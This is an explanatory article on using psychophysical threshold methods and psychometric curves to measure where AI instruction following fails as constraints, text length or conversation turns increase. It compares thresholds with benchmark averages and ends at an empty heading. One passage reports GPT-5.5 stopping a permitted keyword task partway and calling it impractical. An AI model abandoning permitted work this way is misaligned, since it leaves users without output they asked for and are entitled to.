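# Psychophysical threshold methods for measuring where AI instruction following and confidence fail

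## What a threshold is and how psychologists measure one

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how people's responses depend on the strength of a stimulus, such as the loudness of a tone or the pressure of a weight on a finger. Much of the field concerns thresholds. A threshold is roughly the weakest stimulus a person can detect, or the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli. Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They make a task harder in steps, for instance by adding instructions to a request, and measure how hard it can get before the model stops following the request. The терms and procedures come from work on the human senses, where they are easiest to understand.

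### A hearing test

In a standard clinical hearing test, a person wears earphones and presses a button when they hear a tone. Under the British Society of Audiology's *Pure-tone air-conduction and bone-conduction threshold audiometry with and without masking* (2018), the tester starts with a tone the listener can clearly hear, lowers it in steps of 10 decibels (dB, the unit of sound level) until the listener stops responding, then raises it in steps of 5 dB until the listener responds again. The hearing threshold is the lowest level at which the listener responds on at least half of several such ascents, with a minimum of two responses.

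The threshold is set at 50% detection because listeners are inconsistent. Sensitivity fluctuates irregularly, according to the encyclopedia article *Psychophysics*, so a person may hear a faint tone once and miss the identical tone a moment later. In *New approaches to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task*, Shepherd and Hautus (2024) played tones lasting a hundredth of a second to 27 inexperienced listeners and plotted the percentage detected at each level. The points follow a smooth S-shaped curve, from tones that are rarely heard to tones that are nearly always heard, and the curve crosses 50% at 19.82 dB. Detection rises gradually through that level, without a sudden jump.

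### A point on a curve

Psychologists call this kind of curve a psychometric function. It gives the probability of success, such as detecting a tone or picking the heavier of two weights, at each level of the stimulus. To get a threshold, the tester first chooses a percentage of correct responses and then reads off the level at which the curve reaches it. Treutwein (1995) defines the threshold this way in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, a review of the field's methods.

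The choice of percentage is a convention that varies. Clinics and yes/no experiments mostly use 50%. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) gives 75% as a common choice, and the example in the University of Minnesota's textbook chapter *Psychometric Functions* is 80%. Because the curve rises, a higher percentage always means a louder tone. The same listener therefore has a different threshold for each percentage, and a threshold reported without its percentage cannot be compared with anyone else's.

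How much the choice of percentage matters depends on the slope, meaning how quickly success changes around the threshold. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes the slope by the distance between two points on the curve, such as the 50% and 75% levels. If these are one decibel apart, success rises steeply and any reasonable percentage gives nearly the same threshold. If they are ten decibels apart, the listener hears tones only some of the time over a wide range of levels. Two people can have the same 50% threshold but very different slopes.

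Real curves also tend to stop short of 0% and 100%. Treutwein shows data from an experiment in which observers had to say which of nine flickering targets contained a brief gap. Their guess rate, the share they got right with the shortest gaps, was 9.4%, close to the one in nine that blind guessing would give. Their lapse rate, the share they missed even when the gaps were far longer than they needed, was 2.4%.

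Many nineteenth-century psychologists thought that noise hid a sharp edge beneath the smooth curve, a ratio below which a person could not tell two sensations apart. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow doubted this, and in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885) they worked out what each view predicts. If there is a sharp edge, a person judging a difference below it should be right half the time. If errors come from many small random disturbances, the person should be right more than half the time, by a predictable margin, however small the difference.

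They tested themselves with a converted post-office scale that pressed on one finger. An operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or removed it and then added it back. A shuffled pack of cards determined the order, and the subject said which change had come first. In Jastrow's last 1,675 trials, the extra weight was only 0.5% to 2% of the load already on the scale, yet he was right 68% of the time. The errors followed the curve for random disturbances as far down as the two could trace it.

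According to *Psychophysics*, experimenters who remove most sources of distraction sometimes get a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that sensation grows in tiny jumps. But a straight line also rises gradually, so the tester still has to choose a percentage to define the threshold.

### Yes/no answers and forced choices

The hearing test is a yes/no task, and its weakness is that the result depends on how willing a person is to say yes. When experimenters include trials with no tone, listeners occasionally report hearing one. Changing the rewards and penalties changes how often these false alarms occur, even though the listeners' hearing stays the same. A cautious listener and an eager one with identical hearing can therefore get different thresholds.

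In a forced-choice task, the listener hears two intervals, only one of which contains a tone, and must say which one. A cautious listener can no longer answer "I heard nothing." Someone who hears nothing will still guess right half the time, so 50% correct can't serve as the threshold, and testers aim for about 75% instead. Guessing also makes each correct answer less informative, so forced choice needs roughly twice as many trials to reach a stable threshold, according to *Are you sure?*, a study of certainty in visual detection.

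Yes/no and forced-choice tasks can produce closely matching thresholds when the procedure is well designed. Shepherd and Hautus tested their listeners on both and found average thresholds of 20.77 dB for yes/no and 20.40 dB for forced choice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### From Weber and Fechner to adaptive testing

Threshold measurement began in Leipzig in the 1830s with the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, who found that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a roughly constant fraction of the stimulus. According to *Psychophysics*, that fraction is about 1% for brightness, 2% for loudness and 20% for saltiness. Gustav Theodor Fechner, a physicist in the same city, turned this work into a discipline with his 1860 *Elemente der Psychophysik*, which named the field and set out its classical methods. Murray and Link, in *Measuring Psychological Magnitudes*,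 trace the later arrival of the psychometric function in psychophysics to F. M. Urban.

The method of constant stimuli is the most relevant of Fechner's methods here. The tester fixes a handful of levels in advance and presents each of them many times, in random order so that the subject cannot anticipate the next one. Levitt's rule of thumb is to choose levels that span about 10% to 90% success, and finding them often takes a small preliminary experiment. This method measures the whole curve, including its slope and any oddities in its shape. But a tester who wants only the threshold learns little from tones that are obviously audible or obviously inaudible, and many of the trials use such tones.

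Adaptive testing avoids the waste by basing each new level on earlier responses. In the clinical hearing test, for example, the tone gets quieter after a response and louder after a silence. Georg von Békésy built an audiometer that did this continuously. The tone faded while the listener held down a key and grew while the key was up, and a pen traced the level as it moved back and forth across the threshold. Cornsweet (1962) devoted a paper, *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics*, to the step-by-step version, and in 1971 Levitt generalised it to percentages other than 50%. Laboratory computers then made far more elaborate rules practical. In simulations with 60 trials per observer, Chopin and colleagues found the best adaptive methods 11 times more accurate than constant stimuli, as long as success kept rising with the strength of the stimulus.

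### The same curve for a language model

Suppose a tester asks a language model for a product description with fewer than 100 words, no commas, and the word "battery" exactly twice. Each checkable requirement is a constraint, and the number of constraints is the load, which the tester raises to make the task harder. An answer succeeds if it does what the instructions require, which is called compliance. At a given load, success varies for two reasons. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer and then a bad one. Prompts with the same number of constraints are also rarely equally hard.

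The model's success rate starts high and falls as constraints are added, because each one makes its task harder, whereas a louder tone makes the listener's task easier. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites a typical case from Harada and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's GPT-4o up to ten instructions at once. With one instruction, 94% of answers complied. With ten, 21% complied with all of them, so the 50% threshold lies somewhere between one and ten instructions.

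The concept of slope also applies to AI models. Kutomanov describes a 2025 experiment in which models had to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. OpenAI's o3 was almost flawless up to a critical number of words and then deteriorated quickly, whereas GPT-4.1 declined in a straight line. A single threshold would hide that difference, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether there will be some warning before a model fails.

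Stating the percentage is, if anything, more important here than in a clinic, because there is no settled convention. Kutomanov measured how many word-replacement rules GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, could apply in one text with 95% of replacements still right, and found a limit of about 37 or 38. A month later, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) lowered the defining level to 50% and reported capacities between 10 and 36 rules for seven models, including GPT-4o mini. Because accuracy falls as rules are added, a lower percentage should give a higher capacity. The capacity for GPT-4o mini was lower instead, since Kutomanov had also changed which errors counted and how the statistics handled differences in difficulty between prompts. The two figures should not be compared, even though both are called "instruction capacity".

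### Confidence signals

Peirce and Jastrow also recorded how sure the subject was on every trial, on a scale from 0 (no preference for either answer) to 3 (as sure as one can be about such sensations). Over his 1,125 trials, Peirce made fewer errors the more confident he was. He was wrong in 3% of the judgments he marked 3, 10% of those he marked 2, 18% of those he marked 1 and 38% of those he marked 0. Even when he marked 0, feeling that it was "nonsensical to answer at all", he was right about three times in five, which is better than guessing.

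A confidence signal is any output or internal quantity that a tester treats as the subject's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. For a language model, it could be a percentage the model writes next to its answer or the probability it computes for the answer's words. The tester can then plot both confidence and success against load, and look for the load at which confidence no longer differs between right and wrong answers.

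Jastrow's marks show why a tester should be careful with such a signal. When he moved on to smaller weights, his judgment improved with practice, but his confidence fell so far that he never used a mark above 1 in those 1,675 trials. Peirce and Jastrow attributed this to the heavier weights no longer being fresh in his memory. His scale had shifted with the context, so comparing raw marks between the two series would have wrongly suggested that his judgment was getting worse.

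### What the comparison assumes

An audiometer can raise a tone from 20 dB to 25 dB without changing anything else about it. The number of constraints in a prompt is harder to vary in isolation. Kutomanov cites tests in which two models kept every line of a program under 80 characters in 97% and 99% of cases when that was the only rule, but in only 2% and 20% when five other style rules also applied. Some of that drop may reflect a limit on how many rules the models can follow, but some surely comes from conflicts between the rules, so going from one constraint to six also changed the task. Success also has to move in one direction as the number of constraints grows. When Chopin and colleagues simulated observers whose performance rose and then fell, methods that assumed a steady rise gave thresholds with a median error above 4,000%.

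The outcome must be clear, which is easy for a button press but often difficult for a paragraph of text. In the experiment by Harada and colleagues, a checking program passed 21% of the answers to ten-instruction prompts, while a second language model acting as judge passed 66%. Any threshold from those data would depend heavily on which grader was used.

The number of trials also affects how precisely a tester can estimate a success rate. If the true rate at some load is 50%, a tester who runs 25 prompts will typically miss it by about 10 percentage points, and one who runs 100 prompts by about 5. These figures hold only if the trials are comparable. Given a single constraint, GPT-4o complied 62% of the time when the constraint was an exact number of characters and 100% of the time when it was a ban on commas, so a batch that happens to contain many character counts will make the model look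 weaker than it is.

Finally, the subject has to stay the same during the test, but people change. Jastrow's errors fell over months of practice, the thresholds of Shepherd and Hautus's listeners shifted from one block of trials to the next, and the British Society of Audiology suggests a break after 20 minutes because tired listeners give unreliable results. A language model neither tires nor learns from one trial to the next if each prompt opens a new conversation and the system keeps no memory between them. However, the model itself can change, since a company may update the version behind a product name without much notice. Audiologists guard against drift by measuring the first tone again at the end and looking for a cause if the two results differ by more than 5 dB. A tester working with a hosted model can similarly record the exact version and repeat the first load level at the end.

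## When a threshold tells more than a benchmark score

Most tests of instruction following are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts that every model answers. The result is usually an average, such as the share of prompts the model got right. A threshold test needs prompts that differ mainly in load, so a tester has to choose between the two kinds of test before writing any prompts.

### How benchmarks set their difficulty

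The best-known benchmark of this kind, IFEval, appeared in 2023. It has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times, and a program checks every constraint. FollowBench, from 2024, adds one constraint per level, up to five, and GPT-4 judges the open-ended constraints that a program can't check. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1.5 constraints per prompt in IFEval and 3.0 in FollowBench.

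The difficulty of their own benchmark, AgentIF, comes from real products. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, under standing instructions from its developer. Qi and colleagues collected these instructions from 50 agents, including the coding tool Cursor, and paired them with user requests. The 707 prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The best model satisfied every constraint in 27.2% of prompts, and no model satisfied more than 59.8% of the individual constraints.

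GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval and 58.5% on AgentIF. The drop shows that AgentIF is harder, but it doesn't show why. AgentIF's prompts contain more constraints, but they are also far longer, and many of their rules are of kinds that IFEval lacks, such as rules that apply only under a certain condition. The two scores are therefore not enough to work out how many more constraints GPT-4o could handle in prompts like IFEval's.

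IFScale, the business-report test from the previous section, varies only the number of required words. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) raised that number in steps of 10, with five random selections of words at each level. It tested 20 models and found three patterns of decline. The table shows one model for each pattern, with the percentage of required words it included.

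| Shape | Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold decay | o3 (high effort) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Linear decay | GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Exponential decay | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

The "threshold" in "threshold decay" is the bend where o3's curve turns down, which is not a threshold in the psychophysical sense. GPT-4.1's curve has no such bend, but the model still has a 50% threshold, a little below 500 words.

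Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe the exponential models as levelling off at 7% to 15%, but the pattern is simpler when counted in words. Claude 3.5 Haiku included between 39 and 43 keywords whether the prompt listed 50, 100, 250 or 500, so its limit was about 40 and its percentage fell because the list grew. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, used the same kind of count. They fitted a capacity to each of 24 model configurations from 5,993 of the original IFScale reports, without running any model again, and classed those below 100 as weak and those above 350 as strong. They could do this only because IFScale had recorded results at many levels.

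IFScale counts constraints over the whole answer. *LIFT*, a benchmark by Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (October 2026), instead attaches most constraints to individual sections of a document. One task is to write an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships whose history section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times, while the other sections have their own rules. The benchmark has 784 tasks in ten groups. Several groups share the same topics and outlines and differ only in the number of constraints. Goldstein and colleagues ran each of 17 models eight times on every task.

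This design let them keep the number of constraints in a section fixed while adding constraints elsewhere in the document. The added constraints had little effect on strong models. Each step up in constraints elsewhere lowered the section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% for GPT-5.5, compared with 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano. A strong model's threshold, if stated as a total number of constraints, would therefore depend heavily on how the tester had spread them across the document.

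Nearly all the leading models did worse on constraints that applied to the whole answer. None scored above 0.85 on those tasks, although the tasks had far fewer constraints. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.5 first on documents with sections and fifth on those without. Small differences in these scores mean little, because a language model judged the constraints on content and agreed only moderately with human graders (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). But GPT-5.5's drop from 0.96 to 0.71 is not small, so a tester who reports a number of constraints should also report how much of the answer each one covers.

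### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models answer prompts with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 constraints, 100 prompts at each level. An answer passes only if it satisfies every constraint.

| Constraints per prompt | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 60% |

A benchmark that pools all 500 prompts gives both models 60%, which doesn't help a user choose between them. Linear interpolation between the points puts the 50% threshold at 14 constraints for Model A and 16 for Model B. At 80% the order reverses, with A at 12.5 and B at 4, because A falls from 90% to 10% within four constraints while B loses only ten percentage points over the same range. A is therefore the better choice for a prompt with ten constraints, and B is better for one with twenty if the user can check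 the answers and try again.

The average also depends on which levels the benchmark includes. A would score 97% and B 70% on only the prompts with 4, 8 and 12 constraints, but A would score 33% and B 50% on only those with 12, 16 and 20. The harder prompts would still give thresholds of 14 and 16, because they include levels on both sides of each threshold. From the easier prompts, a tester could tell only that both thresholds are above 12.

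An average is more informative when the levels are evenly spaced and cover the whole fall from 100% to 0%. The average then gives the area under the curve, which gives the 50% threshold if the curve is symmetrical. Model A's levels meet this condition, but Model B is still at 40% at the last level, so its average misses much of its decline. Even with a complete set of levels, the average wouldn't show the slope, because a steep curve and a shallow one can have the same area.

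The IFScale results contain a real pair like this. Over the five levels in the earlier table, OpenAI's o4-mini averages 83.7% and GPT-4.1 averages 83.0%. With 250 keywords, o4-mini included 86.8% and GPT-4.1 included 74.0%, but with 500, o4-mini included 34.4% and GPT-4.1 included 48.9%. Linear interpolation between those levels gives 90% thresholds of roughly 205 keywords for o4-mini and 140 for GPT-4.1, and 50% thresholds of roughly 425 and 490. So o4-mini is better for a user who needs nearly every instruction followed, while GPT-4.1 is better if following half of them is enough.

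A benchmark that tests models with a single fixed number of instructions can miss much larger differences between them at other numbers. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each followed between 82% and 85% of instructions when given five, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead. When given twenty, Sonnet followed 60%, Gemini 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

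### Effective context length as a rough threshold

Some benchmarks already report a kind of threshold. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measures how much text a model can use. It varies the length of the input, doubling it repeatedly from 4K to 128K tokens (K means thousand, and tokens are the word fragments that models process). At each length, a model gets 500 examples of each of 13 tasks, such as finding a number hidden among essays or listing the most common words in a long list. The model's "effective length" is the longest tested length at which its average score stays above 85.6%, which is what an older model, Llama 2 7B, scored at 4K.

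GPT-4 and Qwen2 72B were both advertised at 128K, but their effective lengths were 64K and 32K, respectively. Effective length is a coarse threshold, though, because each tested length is double the previous one. A result of 32K means only that the model's score falls below the mark somewhere between 32K and 64K.

Hsieh and colleagues also give no interval to show how much the result could vary by chance. A version of Llama 3 70B modified by the company GradientAI scored 85.4% at 32K, 0.2 percentage points below the threshold, so its effective length was recorded as 16K. The score is based on 6,500 examples. If each example is marked pass or fail, chance typically moves a score near 85% by about 0.4 points, so a second run could easily have doubled the effective length.

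Interpolating between the tested lengths makes the threshold much more stable. For the GradientAI model, the line from 90.8% at 16K to 85.4% at 32K crosses the mark at about 31K. If the model's score at 32K had been half a point higher, the crossing would have moved only to about 34K.

Effective length also leaves out the slope. LWM, a model advertised at a million tokens, scored 82.3% at 4K, so its effective length is below 4K. But at 128K it scored 65.0%, while Qwen2 72B, which has an effective length of 32K, scored 53.7%.

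Hsieh and colleagues also report weighted averages, and a model's rank can depend on how the input lengths are weighted. Qwen2 72B ranks fourth when short inputs count for more and ninth when long inputs do. The researchers chose the two sets of weights to imitate different patterns of use. This is a good reason to prefer an average if a tester knows how often each length occurs in practice, because a weighted average then estimates how often the model will succeed in that use.

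### Ceilings and floors

A test has a ceiling effect when it is so easy that good and very good models get the same score, and a floor effect when it is so hard that nearly all of them fail. IFEval is close to its ceiling. The top three entries on LLM Stats' *IFEval Leaderboard*, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, score 95.0%, 94.3% and 94.3%. With 541 prompts, chance alone moves a score near 95% by about 0.9 percentage points, so these scores don't reliably rank the three models. The few remaining failures may be lapses or faulty checks, so they are weak evidence of how many constraints the models could handle.

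*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints of 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. With eleven constraints, fewer than 2% of answers across all models satisfied every constraint, so a benchmark made only of such prompts would have a floor effect, with most models scoring near zero. Vasileva also reports the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of a model's answers satisfy them all. This number is 7 for GPT-5.5, 6 for Claude Opus 4.7, 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 or fewer for the other twelve. Those twelve are still crowded together because her scale has no level between one constraint and two.

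IFScale went from challenging to too easy in about a year. In May 2026, Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, reran it on three of the original models and roughly reproduced their curves (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). Newer models included all 500 keywords, so Arize extended the range into the thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half the words by 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half by 5,000. GPT-5.5 dipped once, at 4,000, but still included 99% at 5,000.

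Unlike a score, which can't exceed 100%, a threshold has no upper limit. The new models would all have scored 100% on the original test, but their 50% thresholds of roughly 2,000 and 5,000 keywords can still be compared with GPT-4.1's 490. A threshold therefore remains meaningful as models improve, provided that a tester can extend the range without changing the task.

Arize could not do this perfectly, because it needed a much larger vocabulary and had to remove words that set off Claude's safety filter. At very high counts, the models also began to fail in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on internal reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that a coherent report with 4,000 required terms was impractical. A threshold in that range depends on output limits and refusals as well as on the model's ability to keep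 track of instructions.

A threshold for keywords also does not carry over to other constraints. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 keywords, but fewer than half of its answers satisfied seven of Vasileva's constraints at once. Her stricter pass criterion explains only part of this gap. If GPT-5.5 had met each constraint 99% of the time, and its failures were independent, about 93% of its answers would have satisfied all seven. Most of the gap must come from the constraints themselves.

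Arize took its result as evidence that developers can now put very long lists of instructions in a file and expect a model to follow them, though it warned that keywords are only a stand-in for real instructions. Liu and colleagues tested something closer to that use in October 2026. They rewrote instructions from real coding projects so that each required a particular word, usually only in one type of reply, such as an email. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed 91% of the applicable instructions when the file held 40, but only 5% of those same instructions when it held 3,200. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since about 850 instructions applied in the largest file and the reply was supposed to be no longer than 1,200 words. But compliance also fell in a smaller test, from 55% to 31%, when the file grew from 40 instructions to 200. Only about 53 instructions applied in the 200-instruction file,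 so lack of space is a much weaker explanation for that drop.

### What ordinary benchmarks do better

Many failures don't lie on a scale. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) gave 20 varied prompts to 256 models. About 66% of the models found the first prime number after 10,000, but only 8% correctly extracted letters from a word, reversed them and formatted the result. Pass rates ranged from 2.7% to 80.1%. The number of constraints doesn't explain that range, and a threshold test built around any one of the tasks would have missed failures on the others. The survey needed only 20 prompts per model, but with one prompt per task, a failure may depend on the wording.

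AgentIF found a similar spread within a single model. OpenAI's o1-mini satisfied 81% of the constraints that the prompt conveyed through examples, 60% of those it stated plainly and 38% of those that applied only under a condition. A developer who sees these scores can rewrite the conditional rules. A developer who knew only the threshold for the total number of constraints would know to shorten the prompt, but not which rules to rewrite.

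Realism is another reason to use a benchmark like AgentIF. A company about to deploy an agent already has its prompt, with perhaps a dozen constraints and several pages of text. How often the model will succeed with prompts like that matters more to the company than the load at which the model would eventually fail. Threshold tests tend to use artificial material because it is easy to adjust. Hsieh and colleagues, whose RULER benchmark uses only artificial tasks, advise against preferring it to more realistic tests.

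Benchmark scores are also easier to compare than thresholds. LLM Stats lists 64 models on IFEval, and a reader can easily rank them. A threshold depends on the load, percentage and pass criterion that each tester chooses. A shared benchmark settles most such choices in advance, which is very useful when many groups publish results independently.

### Choosing a design

A threshold is a better choice than a benchmark score when the decision concerns a limit, such as how many rules a customer-service prompt can hold before its developer should split it. Besides meeting the conditions in the previous section, such as a steady fall in success, the test must cover a wide enough range of difficulty for every model to succeed at one end and fail at the other. Measuring a threshold takes many prompts at several levels, so it suits a tester with one important question better than one who wants a quick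 survey. It also suits anyone who plans to follow models over several years, since a fixed set of prompts is likely to become too easy.

An ordinary benchmark is better when the intended use already fixes the load, when the important failures differ in kind, or when the aim is to rank many models cheaply. It is also better when the task can't be made harder without becoming a different task, though testers can sometimes estimate each question's difficulty and use that as the load, as adaptive item banks do.

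The two designs also work well in sequence. A tester can first run realistic prompts to find which kinds of constraint cause failures, then increase the number of those constraints to find the limit. Publishing the success rate at every level lets others calculate an average with their own weights or, if the levels cover the range where success drops, a threshold at the percentage they choose.

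## Choosing what to vary and what counts as a pass

Before writing prompts for a threshold test, a tester has to decide which load to raise and what an answer must do to pass. Either decision can double the measured threshold without any change to the model.

### Four possible loads

The number of constraints is the most common choice. It is easy to count, and developers often need to know how many rules a prompt can hold. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) built two benchmarks that vary this number. ManyIFEval has 216 writing tasks, each with one to ten instructions, and StyleMBPP has 500 programming problems, each with one to six style rules. The tasks are the same at every count, so harder tasks can't explain a fall in success.

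A tester can instead keep a single constraint and make it harder, for example by raising an exact word count from 20 to 200. This finds the limit of one skill, but the limit is in units of that constraint, so testers can't convert a limit of 120 words into a number of paragraphs or rules.

Text length is a third option. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, invented a world of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, so that the facts could not be in any model's training data. Five models answered questions about extracts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. They found nearly every fact in extracts of up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku found 82% to 87% of the facts when they were in bullet points, prose or tables, but only 38% when they were in plain lines. The tables also used 37% more tokens than the plain lines for the same facts. A tester who varies length therefore has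 to keep the format constant and state whether length is measured in tokens or facts.

The fourth load is the number of turns in a conversation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,245 conversations with four to ten user messages, which introduced one to three constraints. A program checked the model's last reply. Conversation length made no detectable difference to how often models obeyed the constraints, and they obeyed those from the first message as often as recent ones. The number of turns would be a poor load within that range, because a threshold exists only if success falls as the load increases. However, the paper cites other work in which accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations.

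Whichever load a tester chooses, the rest of the prompt should stay the same, including its layout. Eliav estimated that Gemini Flash's compliance gave way at about 82 rules when the list was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and at about 46 when the same list was in the user's message. Wording also affects compliance. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, GPT-5-mini followed 20% of the instructions in a plain list of twenty, but 32% after another model had rewritten the list as an organised checklist.

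### Why one more constraint is not always one more unit

Counting constraints ignores how widely they vary in difficulty. When Vasileva gave 15 models one constraint at a time, they produced the right number of bullet points 99% of the time, but wrote a text that correctly stated its own word count only 22% of the time. The curve falls too quickly if hard constraints are more common at high counts, and too slowly if easy ones are.

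Eliav's prompts have the second problem. Every prompt contained the same five demanding rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, and the other rules were words to include or avoid. The demanding rules therefore made up half of a ten-rule prompt but only 3% of a 160-rule prompt. Kutomanov's word-replacement rules are much more uniform because they all have the same form and none depends on another.

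A model can fail to follow two instructions together even when it reliably follows each one alone. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always succeeded when asked for exactly five bullet points or for a section listing at least two assumptions. It never did both at once, although a single list of five bullets could have satisfied both instructions. Of the 216 pairs of instructions that one answer could satisfy, Sonnet failed 26 significantly more often than its separate success rates predicted. Such conflicts don't fully explain why compliance falls as instructions accumulate, since GPT-5-mini had the fewest, at 23, but its compliance fell furthest.

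Other combinations are impossible to satisfy. The same study drew its prompts at random from 22 instructions without checking whether they were compatible, on the grounds that nobody checks real prompts either. In 15 of the 231 possible pairs, the instructions contradict each other. For example, an answer can't have both at most 50 words and at least 150, and valid JSON, a strict data format, can't include the headings that other instructions require.

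A prompt with twenty of the 22 instructions leaves out only two, which is never enough to remove all the contradictions. Checking the list of contradictory pairs shows that any answer must break at least two of the twenty instructions, and usually three or four. Even a perfect model could therefore follow at most 80% to 90% of them, so Sonnet's 60% is a less severe failure than it appears.

### Building fair sets of constraints

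Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, published in August 2026, uses most of the available remedies. It draws each prompt's constraints at random from a pool of 36 types, which keeps their average difficulty roughly level as the count rises. Vasileva checked this by comparing how often models satisfied the chosen constraints when each was given alone, and found no significant difference between counts. She also shuffled the order of the constraints within each prompt, and a constraint's position had almost no relation to whether models satisfied it.

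The numbers inside the constraints come from fixed ranges. For example, an exact word count is always between 40 and 60. Otherwise, a prompt with more constraints might also contain stricter ones, and the tester would be raising the number of constraints and their strictness at once.

Before accepting a prompt, a program checks its constraints for contradictions. For example, one constraint requires the first letters of the sentences' last words to spell a hidden five-letter word, so the text must have exactly five sentences. This conflicts with a constraint that requires three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, which means at least six sentences. The program rejects about 32% of random sets of four constraints and 98% of sets of twelve. Constraints that conflict with many others therefore become rare in large sets, so a tester should compare the difficulty of the constraints that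 remain, as Vasileva did, and not rely on the random draw alone.

Xu and colleagues checked for impossible tasks differently. They had a strong model attempt each task up to eight times and kept the task only if at least one attempt satisfied every constraint. This removes tasks with contradictions that nobody thought to list, but it also removes tasks that are possible but too hard for that model. Those tasks are probably more common at high constraint counts, so the filter can make a curve look flatter than it should.

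Text length needs similar care. Eliav asked different questions at each length, and Gemini Flash seemed to improve from 90% to 100% as one format of the text grew from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. But its accuracy did not improve on a set of 20 questions repeated at every length, so the new questions must have been easier. Repeating a few identical items at every level is an easy way to detect such changes in difficulty.

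### The product rule

There are two common ways to score answers that must satisfy several constraints. The per-constraint rate is the share of constraints that a model satisfies. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that satisfy every constraint. An answer that satisfies nine of ten constraints adds nine successes to the per-constraint rate and none to the all-pass rate.

Suppose a model satisfies each constraint with probability *p*, and that failing one constraint makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. It satisfies two constraints with probability *p* × *p*, three with probability *p* × *p* × *p*, and *k* constraints with probability *p* to the power *k*. To find the 50% threshold, set this equal to one half:

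*k* = log(0.5) / log(*p*)

With *p* = 0.95, the threshold is about 13.5 constraints. The model follows each constraint in a 13-constraint prompt as reliably as it follows that constraint alone, but it has more chances to make a mistake.

| Per-constraint rate | 50% threshold for all-pass |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 constraints |
| 90% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 13.5 |
| 98% | 34.3 |
| 99% | 69.0 |

Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the threshold. An improvement from 98% to 99% would be hard to notice in a per-constraint score, but it doubles the number of constraints at which half the answers are perfect. Loosening the pass criterion to allow one violation per answer also raises the threshold, from 13.5 to about 33 constraints for the 95% model.

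The results for GPT-4o on ManyIFEval fit the rule closely, provided that *p* is the rate at each count:

| Instructions | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-constraint rate | 94% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 85% |
| Product rule | 94% | 73% | 56% | 41% | 20% |
| Observed all-pass rate | 94% | 73% | 57% | 39% | 21% |

If the per-constraint rate had stayed at 94%, the all-pass rate at ten instructions would have been 54%. The added chances to fail therefore account for the drop from 94% to 54%, and worse compliance with individual instructions accounts for the further drop to 21%. A tester who reported only the all-pass rate couldn't separate these two effects.

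Harada and colleagues made the same comparison for six models. Their predictions for ten instructions were wrong by an average of 34 percentage points when they multiplied the success rates of instructions tested alone, and by 2 points when they multiplied the rates of instructions tested alongside nine others.

They also fitted an early psychometric function for constraint counts, using logistic regression (an S-shaped curve) with the number of instructions as the only input. It predicted the all-pass rate on new tasks to within 4 points at five instructions and 2 points at ten, on average. About 50 tasks at each count were enough for a stable fit. Extrapolation was less accurate. A curve fitted to prompts with up to five instructions missed the rate at ten by 15 points on average, while one fitted to prompts with up to nine missed it by 3.

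An average per-constraint pass rate can give a poor estimate of how often a response meets every constraint if one constraint is much harder than the rest. With all six StyleMBPP rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied 80% of individual rules. If each rule independently had an 80% chance of being satisfied, about 26% of programs would satisfy all six. Only 1% did, because the model almost always broke the limit on line length.

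### Is there a sudden collapse?

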